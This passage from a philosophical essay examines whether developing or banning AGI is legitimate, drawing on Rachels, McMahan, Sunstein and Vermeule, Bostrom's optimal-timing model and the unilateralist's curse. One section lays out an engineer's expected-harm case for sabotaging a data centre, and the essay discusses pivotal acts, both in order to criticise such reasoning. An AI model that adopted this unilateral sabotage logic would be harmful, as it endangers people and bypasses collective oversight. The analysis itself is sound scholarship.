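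In the earlier numerical example, building and stopping lead to equal expected deaths when *p*, the probability that building kills everyone, is 1.25%. Someone who accepts Rachels's thesis should be indifferent at that point, while someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die should want to stop. Suppose, crudely, that a death from building counts *k* times as heavily as a death that stopping fails to prevent. The break-even probability is then 1.25% ÷ *k*. The confident managers, who put *p* at 0.1%, may still build if *k* is 10, which makes the break-even probability 0.125%, but not if *k* is 20, which lowers it to about 0.06%. Kagan and Kamm would both distrust this arithmetic, because they doubt that moral considerations simply add up. Still, the managers need a view about *k* as well as a low estimate of *p*, and they can't determine *k* by experiment.

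The asymmetry looks much weaker when a cure is close. Suppose an AI system has designed a drug for a fatal cancer, and trials have gone well. A larger model that will adjust the drug to each patient's tumour is nearly finished. The government then bans training the larger model, and the woman who was first in the queue dies a month later.

Saying that she lost nothing because she never had the drug would be glib. The government also differs from Batman, who kept his own golf clubs. It uses the force of law to stop someone else from handing over theirs, whereas the Joker used only persuasion.

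Philosophers test such cases with a story about a burning building. A man jumps, a firefighter puts a net beneath him, and an enemy pulls the net away. Jeff McMahan says the enemy does harm, even though the net hadn't yet caught anyone. But he says a donor who cancels a gift that would have saved lives in a poor village merely allows harm, because the aid was his own and hadn't yet started to work. A laboratory that withdraws its own unfinished drug resembles the donor, while a government that forbids the drug is closer to the enemy, though it acts without malice. Matthew Hanser instead puts preventing a rescue in a category of its own, but thinks it is worse than merely allowing harm when the resources for the rescue belong to someone else. Samuel Rickless counts every removal of a safety net as allowing harm, and says the enemy only seems to do something worse because he is malicious.

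On McMahan's and Hanser's views, then, the ban needs a stronger justification than a refusal to help would. It still isn't equivalent to killing the woman for no reason, because the government believes it is protecting everyone, while the enemy had nobody else to protect. Lawmakers could also exempt the drug or repeal the ban.

The woman's case doesn't extend easily to every patient who might one day benefit from AGI. For most of them there is no drug and no queue, so the government wouldn't be removing anything already in place that would save them. The uncertainty of their cures doesn't set them apart, since extinction is uncertain too, and an uncertain harm can still be an imposed risk. A ban on all advanced AI therefore becomes harder to defend as particular treatments come within reach, and a developer that can point to such a treatment has a stronger complaint than one that can point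 only to AGI's general promise.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

A developer accused of risking everyone's life has a familiar excuse. If this developer stopped, a rival would build the same thing, so the developer has made nobody worse off. This excuse depends on taking a world in which a rival builds AGI as the baseline, which the developer defends by claiming that a world without AGI is unavailable.

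The excuse sounds bad in other settings. Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. The victim is no worse off because Franz turned up, but Franz has plainly killed him, and she thinks Hans's availability doesn't lessen the wrong at all. *Killing and Letting Die* makes the same point about anyone who kills a person somebody else would have killed moments later. Cases like these are a serious problem for the counterfactual account of harm, and so for anyone who relies on the inaction baseline alone.

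But Franz did his victim no good by taking Hans's place, whereas some AI developers claim to be safer than their rivals. If a careful laboratory lowers the probability of extinction from 12% to 10% by joining the race, people have some reason to be glad that it joined. The excuse therefore depends on facts about its rivals and its effect on them, including whether its presence makes them hurry.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) why he was leaving the funder after about seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in that. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every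 living human. Ideally, he thinks, no single government or multilateral project would be either, but he is less sure that policy could achieve this if anyone ever builds superintelligence.

He doesn't think that medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He adds that this is probably true even for selfish people who care only about the near term, because a delay of at least a few years to improve safety would serve them better. The only viable justification he sees is the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway. He knows that people abuse this justification, such as someone who says that others will build it and wants "to be part of the action". He would prefer to restrain everyone, through coordination and enforcement, until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely.

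Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company now trying to build superintelligence from doing so, but that this doesn't settle what one company should do while the others carry on. He tentatively judges that Anthropic does more good than harm, partly because it can model good industry practices and share evidence of danger. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he warns that the comparison must include what its staff would be doing instead. He wants the company to support a restraint on everyone and to watch closely how much risk its own work adds. He thinks it may at some point have to drop out alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

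One reader replied that the essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a salary and shares could distort his views. But he can consistently condemn a situation in which any company may impose such a risk, and want governments to end it, without believing that one company's departure would end it.

The excuse becomes circular when every racer uses it. Suppose five laboratories are racing, and the probability of extinction is 10% as long as at least one of them continues. If any one of them stops alone, the probability stays at 10%, so each can say that it imposes no risk. The five contributions then add up to zero, although everybody on Earth still faces the 10% risk. Now suppose that any single departure would slow the race a little and lower the probability to 9.5%. Each laboratory would then be responsible for half a percentage point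 and the five together for 2.5 points, which leaves 7.5 points for which nobody is responsible.

The managers of each laboratory treat the other laboratories' decisions as background conditions they can't control. But the others are racing for the same reason, so each laboratory's decisions are part of the background that its rivals cite. None of them has given a reason for anyone to build AGI in the first place.

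Some uses of the excuse are not circular. Carlsmith notes that some competitors and possible entrants say things that suggest they would charge ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. This is his answer to the argument that the race seems to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by racing whatever the others do but all would do better if all stopped, and that Anthropic should therefore follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. If two of five laboratories would race regardless, the other three can honestly cite those two as their excuse, but not one another. They would still have to show that a race of five is safer than a race of two. And if rivals are their only justification, they can't object to an effective ban on all five, because it would remove that justification.

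The excuse that rivals will build AGI anyway also weakens the complaint about lost cures, because those rivals will presumably deliver the cures too. Patients then lose little when one laboratory halts. A manager can't easily claim both that millions will die if her laboratory stops and that stopping is pointless because others will do the same work. She could reconcile the two claims by arguing that the rivals are slower or more reckless, but outsiders would have to take her word for it unless they could check.

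### Who picks the baseline

Philosophers haven't agreed on which baseline is correct. Alastair Norcross holds that no act is harmful in itself. An act is only better or worse than particular alternatives, so calling it harmful means choosing one to compare it with. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard account against him. Unruh rejects the counterfactual account, which others still defend. We can't simply rely on common sense either, because Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they classify it as doing harm or allowing it. Someone who already dislikes bans may for that reason see a ban as harming patients rather than allowing them to come to harm.

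In the invented example, the developer's managers and the government's officials disagreed about *p*. Suppose a perfect forecaster tells them both that *p* is exactly 1.25%, the break-even point. The managers point to their rivals and say that the developer is imposing almost no risk, while the soldiers are taking cures from the sick. The officials compare both acts with a world that has no AGI, and say that the ban takes nothing from the sick while the developer risks everyone's life. Each side has picked the baseline on which its own act imposes least, and neither has asked the people who would bear the consequences which baseline they would accept. An actor that picks its own baseline therefore decides part of the question alone, however good its estimates are.

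## Deciding by expected harm alone

Suppose a dam operator must open one of two gates before the wall bursts. One gate floods a village of 30 people and the other a village of 3,000. Nobody in either village has agreed to a flood. If the operator opens neither gate because she feels she has no right to weigh some lives against others, all 3,030 people will die.

Her position is the best case for step 5, the reduction to expected harm, which holds that without consent, legitimacy depends only on expected harms and benefits. AGI might kill everyone, and a ban might leave millions of people to die of diseases that AGI would have cured. A government that declines to compare the two will still have some policy on AGI, and people may die because of it.

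### Governments and omissions

The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) made this argument about the death penalty in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* They start from a study that estimated that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders. They don't vouch for the figure, but ask what would follow if it were right. If two packages of policies against murder differed only in that one included executions, a state that kept the milder package would be choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. They argue that the state couldn't call this a mere omission, because it must have some policy on murder. They compare it to an absolute monarch who writes every law on homicide and then, when her subjects kill each other, claims a private person's liberty not to intervene.

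They limit the argument to governments. They grant that individuals may have good reasons to treat harming as worse than failing to help. For example, a general duty to assist strangers would take away much of people's freedom. Officials can't use that excuse when citizens ask them for protection. So a government is accountable for the patients it might have saved if it bans AGI, and for the risk if it permits AGI. The argument gives less support to a developer who says that halting would kill people, because a private company doesn't set policy for everyone else.

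Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replied in the same issue of the journal. She accepts that governments are a special kind of moral agent, and objects only to extending this insight from civil regulation to criminal justice. She argues that Sunstein and Vermeule can equate executions with murders the state failed to deter only if they also give up the distinction between killing on purpose and causing deaths recklessly or even knowingly. Steiker adds that a punishment can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. She also warns that their reasoning could oblige a state to inflict punishments far more brutal than execution, or to harm a murderer's innocent relatives, if that deterred enough murders. *Killing in Good Conscience* likewise objects that the argument proves too much, because its logic would justify other injustices by the state.

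AI policy is mostly regulation, so Steiker's concession matters here as much as her objection. A ban on AGI isn't meant to kill patients, and permission to build it isn't meant to cause extinction, so her distinction favours neither policy. The distinction does matter, though, to how a government carries out its policy. Suppose officials could delay AGI by a year either by cutting the power to a district, which would probably cause one fatal road accident, or by assassinating one researcher. The expected number of deaths is the same, so step 5 treats the two methods as equally legitimate, which hardly anyone would accept.

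Sunstein and Vermeule reply that most philosophers who believe in absolute-sounding prohibitions allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. Killing one person to save eighteen plausibly qualifies, and killing one to save eight billion surely would. So how a death comes about matters less as the stakes rise. But the exception applies only if the lives really are at stake, and an official who merely believes they are may be killing a researcher for nothing.

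Even the figure of eighteen was later called into doubt. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed three decades of such studies and concluded that they cannot be used to determine whether executions raise the murder rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. Those studies drew on records of real executions and murders, but no records exist of what happens after a launch of AGI.

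### Bostrom's calculation

The most developed comparison of the harms of building and waiting is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about extinction. He compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than the popular one of Russian roulette. The patient can expect to live a few more months without the operation, with a daily risk of death that slowly rises. He may die on the operating table, but if he survives he gains many years of better health.

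Humanity resembles this patient because about 170,000 people die every day from all causes. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Stopping led to 100 million deaths in the earlier numerical example, and at the present rate that many people die in about nineteen months.

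The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later. Bostrom leaves that view for future work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

His simplest model offers two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. (Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.) If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07%. At that constant risk, a person would live for about 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises average life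 expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of extinction, the average comes to 140 years.

The general version also accounts for quality of life. Launching is better when *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the corresponding qualities of life. If life after AGI were both far longer and twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to nearly 99%.

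Few people would launch at such odds if they could wait for something safer, so Bostrom next supposes that safety research lowers the risk every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. If the risk starts at 50%, his formula gives these results:

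| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate speed. There is no point in waiting for research that achieves almost nothing, and very fast research is soon finished.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so in one version each extra year is worth less the more years a person already has. This makes waiting more attractive. Another version separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the real system to study, so in many scenarios the best plan is to pause then,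 for a few months to a few years. In some scenarios it is worth hurrying to reach that stage. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A further version adds safety tests, and the best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

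He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can directly set the date of AGI, and a clumsy attempt to delay it could drive the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. He worries less about a pause in which the leading developer gives up part of its own lead than about a government moratorium, partly because the developer's pause ends when a rival catches up. When a reader complained that the analysis left no place for the patient's preferences, he replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it.

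### What the answer depends on

The 97% limit depends on the 1,400 years. With that figure, launching comes out ahead in the model at almost any risk anyone proposes. Suppose instead that AGI improved medicine without curing ageing, so that the average person could expect 60 more years rather than 40. At a 20% risk of extinction, launching gives 0.8 × 60 = 48 years, which still beats 40. If AGI raised the figure only to 45 years, launching would give 0.8 × 45 = 36, and it would be better to stop. Stopping would also be better if the figure stayed at 60 but the risk were 40%, since 0.6 × 60 is also 36.

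Bostrom considers the 60-year case himself and notes that the tolerable risk is still fairly high, at one in three. That is much higher than most people would accept for a flight but much lower than 97%, and some informed people think the real risk is above one in three.

The limit also depends heavily on how much we care about the distant future. Suppose each year of life counts 3% less for every year we must wait for it, which is Bostrom's medium discount rate. His formulas then give a limit of about 44% for the choice between launching now and never launching, even if success still brings 1,400 years of life, because most of those years are so far away that they count for little.

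Nobody can measure any of these inputs. No one can launch AGI repeatedly to see how often it causes extinction, and no one has observed a person whom AGI has kept alive for centuries. The discount rate expresses how much someone cares about later years, so no experiment could discover it. A developer who reports that launching is better by 48 years to 40 is therefore reporting mainly its own assumptions, and cutting one of them by a quarter, from 60 years to 45, reverses the answer.

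The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter and makes it hard to claim that waiting is harmless. But it can't settle a dispute between parties who disagree about the inputs, which is what the managers and officials in the earlier example wanted it to do.

### One operation on eight billion patients

A patient consents to heart surgery, but the developers of AGI would affect everybody at once, including people who have refused consent and people who have never heard of AGI.

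The patients also differ in how long they would live without the surgery. Suppose that a successful AGI launch would leave each person with 60 years to live. A man with 10 years left gains on average from any launch with a risk below about 83%, because 1 − 10/60 is about 0.83. A young woman with 55 years left gains only if the risk is below about 8%. At a risk of 20%, each can expect 48 years on average, which is 38 more than he has now and 7 fewer than she has. Bostrom acknowledges that such conflicts exist, and averaging over the population doesn't remove them.

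Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calls the paper's omission of consent "shockingly elitist". He wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This requirement goes further than his earlier call for democratic consent, which began with elections and American regulation. It wouldn't forbid AGI, since a majority might vote for it, but a developer would have to ask for consent even if the estimate of *x* were favourable.

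Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people want. Suppose someone asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years. He expects most would find the question absurd rather than answer 20%, or even 1%. A defender of the model could reply that people misjudge their own interests. Häggström answers that this is paternalism, and that he doesn't favour paternalism that accepts a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives.

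He also doesn't accept that the paper only explores what follows from one assumption. He calls the passage about the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this question before the impersonal one. This complaint has some merit, because the paper ends with practical advice, and busy readers tend to remember advice better than the conditions attached to it. But that doesn't make the calculation less correct, and Bostrom is entitled to ask what a view implies without endorsing it.

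A more damaging objection comes from one of Bostrom's footnotes, where he remarks that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, rather than the probability that everyone does. If a machine were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected without it. By the standard of average life expectancy, we should therefore switch the machine on, even though it would kill about 7.8 billion people and leave 240 million alive.

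Bostrom replied to the reader who raised this that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that a risk can raise life expectancy without being acceptable. He pointed out that the machine would produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who survived. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of humanity differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the two had exactly parallel results.

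The last reply is sensible, but accepting it means rejecting step 5. If two choices with the same expected results can differ in whether they are acceptable, something besides expected results matters. Steiker made much the same point about executions. Bostrom can agree with her, because he never claimed that life expectancy decides what is legitimate. But a developer who relies on his figures to justify a launch has to claim something like that.

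The critic went further and argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future people should prefer the machine to the gamble. The machine's 240 million survivors could have children, while the gamble, with its 97% chance of extinction, would probably leave nobody to have any. So if the machine is horrible, the gamble must be worse. The argument also applies to the more cautious models, though with smaller numbers. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date still carries a 32% risk. For existing people, the expected deaths are the same as if 32% of them were killed for certain.

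In the same scenario, the best time to launch depends heavily on whether future people count. Launching after 8.8 years gives the people now alive an average of about 774 more years of life. Waiting 40 years would lower that average to roughly 507, because nearly two-thirds of them would have died in the meantime, so the longer wait is worse on the person-affecting view. But it would also raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 68% to about 94%. People who are not yet born would lose everything if humanity went extinct but little from the delay, so anyone who gives them much weight will want to wait.

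Critics add that, on the person-affecting view, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and we are lucky that none did. Bostrom defends studying the view as one part of a more plausible position, though he doesn't endorse it as a complete account of ethics. He notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in future millennia. They do, but most would presumably still regard the end of their country as a disaster, even if every living citizen died happy.

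### The missing premise

According to step 4 of the argument, we cannot rank the options by lack of consent. Step 5 follows from this only if we add the unstated premise that, apart from outcomes, only consent can make a decision legitimate.

The case for step 5 doesn't support this premise. The dam operator and a government that must choose a policy on AGI both have to count lives, but it doesn't follow that they may ignore everything else. Sunstein and Vermeule themselves say that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions "only begins the analysis".

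The premise also looks false in ordinary life. Suppose a judge is certain that a defendant is guilty, and he is. She sentences him without a hearing to five years, the same sentence he would have received after a fair trial. He serves no extra time, and he wouldn't have consented to a trial either. Yet he has a justified grievance, because the judge never let him answer the charge. Neither consent nor the outcome explains his grievance, so something else must be able to make a decision legitimate or illegitimate.

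A defender of step 5 might say that hearings matter only because judges who skip them convict more innocent people. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest defending the rule that a court must acquit if it has reasonable doubt in a similar way, on the grounds that false convictions may do more damage than false acquittals. Perhaps all good procedures can be justified this way. If so, expected harm itself gives us a reason to keep them, and a developer can't skip an outside check merely because its own figures look good. It would have to count the harm that follows when everyone with good-looking figures skips the check.

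The defender must therefore accept either that procedures matter in themselves, which makes step 5 false, or that they matter because they prevent harm, which makes a single estimate of the harm from launching AGI too narrow a basis for deciding. On the second option, step 5 can stand as worded, but it no longer leads to the licence, the permission for any confident actor to act on its own estimates.

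### The builder and the saboteur

Without some such limit, the licence covers people who want to stop AGI as well as people who want to build it. Suppose a manager and an engineer at the same laboratory agree that launching its new system carries a 40% risk of extinction. The manager believes success would bring 1,400 years of life, so he expects an average of 0.6 × 1,400 = 840 years and decides to launch. The engineer believes success would bring only 60 years, so she expects an average of 36 years with a launch and 40 without one, and decides to blow up the data centre.

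On her figures, the launch would shorten the average person's life by four years, which adds up to 32 billion years across humanity. She should also count the harm done by sabotage. Guards may die, and Bostrom lists violent radicalisation among the ways agitation for a pause could go wrong. But if the average victim loses 40 years, killing a million people would destroy only 40 million years of life. If the sabotage stops AGI for good, it would still save 800 times as many years as it destroys.

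The manager will be horrified, but step 5 leaves him few objections. He can't object that her victims never consented, because the people he puts at risk haven't either. He can't say that a million is too many people to kill, because he has accepted a 40% chance of killing eight billion. He also can't complain that nobody has verified her figure of 60 years, because nobody has verified his figure of 1,400. He can say that her estimate is wrong, but she will say the same of his. If there are many such people, whoever is most mistaken may well be the first to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

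## Why the most confident actor is likely to be mistaken

In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and none of them had, but Austin need not have been unusually careless. If enough people are able to do something harmful, one of them will probably misjudge it and act.

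Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) tell this story and turn it into a model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The model suits step 6 of the argument, the licence for any confident actor to act on its own estimates, because it assumes nearly everything a defender of the licence believes. In the model, all the actors care only about the common good, and only outcomes count.

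Suppose *N* laboratories could each launch an AGI. The launch has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each laboratory sees *V*\* plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and is independent of the other laboratories' errors. It launches if its estimate comes out above zero. Let *F*(*d*) be the probability that an error is no greater than *d*. If *V*\* is negative, a laboratory launches by mistake whenever its error is greater than −*V*\*, which happens with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The probability that at least one of them launches is then

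*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value of launching is −1 and each laboratory's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory launches only if its error is above +1, which has a probability of about 16%. With five laboratories, the probability that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one launches about 58% of the time.

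| Laboratories able to launch | Chance that at least one launches | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.87 |

The laboratories are equally good at estimating in every row of the table, and their average estimate stays at about −1, which is correct. But whether anyone launches depends on the highest estimate, which rises with the number of laboratories estimating. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates a painting wins it and pays too much.

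A laboratory that wants to launch might be right that it is better informed than the others. If its errors are half as large as theirs, it will launch a harmful system only about 2% of the time. But the licence also covers the other four laboratories, and the chance that at least one of the five launches is still 51%. The laboratory would need a permission that applied only to itself, and to get one it would have to persuade other people that it is better informed.

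In the model, the value of a launch doesn't depend on who launches. That assumption is roughly true of publishing the recipe for a virus, but it fits AGI badly, because a careful laboratory might launch a safer AGI than a careless one would. This difference probably makes matters worse, since the laboratory least worried about the danger is likely to launch first and to take the fewest precautions.

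### Halts that need everyone

In a Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. Only one giantess refused, so he stayed there. Bostrom and colleagues use the myth to show that the curse also applies in reverse, when any one actor can spoil something good.

Suppose a worldwide halt to AGI development would be worth +1 but would work only if all five laboratories joined. Each laboratory wrongly concludes that the halt would be harmful about 16% of the time, so at least one refuses 58% of the time and the halt fails. This is the same arithmetic as before with the sign changed. Treaties that need every signatory's ratification have this weakness, and so does the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do good.

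A single actor can launch an AGI, or publish the full design of a dangerous model so that anybody can run it, but a voluntary halt requires the agreement of every developer able to continue. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and each country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone together. This pressure adds to the unilateralist's curse, because the laboratories in the model have nothing to gain from refusing to halt.

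A national law binds even the one laboratory that disagrees, so a single honest mistake no longer ends the halt within that country. The problem remains between countries, because one government can decline to pass such a law.

In the model, a secret act to stop all other developers belongs with the launch, even though it has the same aim as a halt, because one actor can do it without anyone's agreement. Suppose that destroying the world's AI data centres would do more harm than good, with a value of −1, and that ten groups could try it, including laboratories, intelligence agencies and a few engineers. At least one of them will wrongly decide to go ahead 82% of the time. The engineer who planned to blow up her laboratory's data centre and a laboratory that plans a pivotal act are both in the same position as Austin with his rabbits. There will therefore be too few good halts by agreement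 and too many harmful attempts to force one. The failure of a sensible treaty is no evidence that someone's estimate of the value of sabotage is right, though she may feel that sabotage is the only option left.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. An actor who wants the common good and could act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's overall bias. They describe three ways to do this.

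The simplest remedy is to deliberate together. If the five laboratories pooled their evidence and acted on the average of their estimates, a launch worth −1 would go ahead only about 1% of the time. But the laboratories may not trust one another, or may not know who else is close to AGI. The evidence may be dangerous to share. And people who have read the same reports often still disagree.

An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the painting is worth, because she knows that if she wins, everybody else thought it was worth less. Similarly, a laboratory should judge a launch's value on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this makes a laboratory when the true values of possible launches are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation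 1. A laboratory on its own should launch if its estimate is above zero. With two laboratories the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to about 1. At that threshold, four laboratories launch a system worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% at a threshold of zero. They still launch a system worth +1 about 94% of the time, so the extra caution seldom prevents a launch that good.

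The last way is to defer to a group rule even while privately disagreeing with the result. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule helps. If the tallest of the five decides, the chance of a harmful launch falls from 58% to 16%, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%. Where law or custom already prevents lone action, deferring to it may be enough. Actors who can't communicate can imagine how a vote would go and abide by that.

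Such deference has worked at least once in science. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 reached broad agreement on guidelines.

A vote among the laboratories able to build AGI would select for optimists, since it would leave out everyone who never founded a laboratory because they thought AGI was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues see this problem and mention that a vote might include everyone affected, but they leave open who should vote. They also ask whether an actor that intends to ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote.

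An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also warns that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can break it up by walking out, and the public is better off if they keep doing so. Five AI companies that learned to act as a group might avoid some terrible mistakes, but they might also become harder for anyone else to restrain.

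### Does it happen outside the model?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse does much damage in most of life. A researcher whose computer identifies a promising malaria drug, with a warning about side effects, should almost certainly pass it on, because years of trials will follow, many of them designed to catch such dangers. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these ideas do fail, but society benefits from the few that succeed and can absorb the losses from the rest.

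Armstrong thinks the curse matters where no such safeguard exists, as with small chances of extreme disaster, badly regulated fields and new technologies. One of his examples is leaded petrol, because governments in the 1920s were in no position to catch the harm it did. He adds that future AI belongs in all three categories. His response therefore narrows the range of cases where the curse applies without weakening it for AGI.

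Governments have begun to act since he wrote. In June 2026 the US government ordered all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models suspended, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But the order came after the models' release. An order issued after release can still restrict a product that turns out to be risky, but it would be too late if the launch had killed everyone.

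A different objection is that acting alone has mostly been good for the world. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and difficulty already discourage people from acting alone, and that a principle of conformity would discourage them further.

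Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. In 2013 they admitted it was embarrassing that their principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They suggest that we may remember lone successes better than lone failures, that the curse may have done good by offsetting an excess of deference, or that humanity was simply lucky. A long run of luck would normally be hard to believe, but less so if the separate gambles were really one large bet on science that happened to succeed.

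None of these answers depends on AGI, but AGI strengthens them. Nobody could have recorded a lone act that killed everyone, so we can't use history to estimate how often to expect one. Tubman and Schindler risked their own lives to rescue particular people, and Petrov's judgement made a nuclear war less likely, whereas a laboratory that launches AGI on its own estimate could endanger everyone. The offsetting explanation doesn't help the laboratory's case either, because competition already pushes it towards launching, and the curse adds to that pressure rather than balancing it.

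Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the secret Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is a harder case. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to read the papers. Widening the vote probably wouldn't help an AI developer, since most Americans in the poll mentioned earlier thought AI was already advancing too quickly. A wider vote might be more helpful to an employee who leaks a laboratory's safety results.

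One reader of the essay suggested a rule that would keep the benefits of dissent: "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Under this rule, Galileo could publish whatever he liked about the planets, and a laboratory could defend an unpopular estimate of the risk without launching on that basis.

### What a perfectly rational actor would do

The laboratories in the basic model are rather naive. Each acts on its first impression and never wonders why nobody else has launched. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors can manage the curse without even communicating, so one could conclude that it is a problem only for actors who are not rational enough.

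Suppose the managers of five laboratories each have only a favourable or an unfavourable impression of the launch to go on, and each impression is right 84% of the time. Good and bad launches were equally likely beforehand, and the stakes are equally large either way. A manager with a favourable impression notices that her choice makes a difference only if the other four hold back. If they hold back because their impressions were unfavourable, there are four unfavourable impressions against her favourable one, and the probability that the launch is good drops below 1%, so she holds back too.

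But the other managers can reason the same way, and they may all be holding back for the same reason, whatever their impressions were. In that case she learns nothing from their silence and should trust her own impression after all. The laboratories can escape this loop if each one with a favourable impression launches only some of the time, about 46% in this example. A bad launch then goes ahead 32% of the time, compared with 58% for naive laboratories, and a good one fails to happen about 8% of the time. A majority vote would make each of these errors only 3% of the time, so even rational laboratories would do much better to talk to one another.

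The objection also doesn't support the licence. The licence permits a manager to act on her own estimate as it stands, and the rational manager avoids the curse by refusing to do that. Few real managers calculate how to correct their estimates during a race, because they would have to know how many rivals could launch, how reliable each rival's judgement was and how each was reasoning about the others.

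### Shared mistakes

The formula assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. AI researchers read the same papers, move between the same few companies and talk at the same parties. If a popular safety test has a flaw, every laboratory that relies on it may be wrong at the same time.

Shared errors weaken the curse, because five laboratories that always agree are no more likely than one to launch by mistake. Shared errors also weaken the remedy. The table gives the chance that five laboratories launch a system worth −1, under two rules and three assumptions about their errors. "Half" means half the variance in each laboratory's error comes from a source they all share.

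| Share of the error in common | Any one laboratory may launch | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
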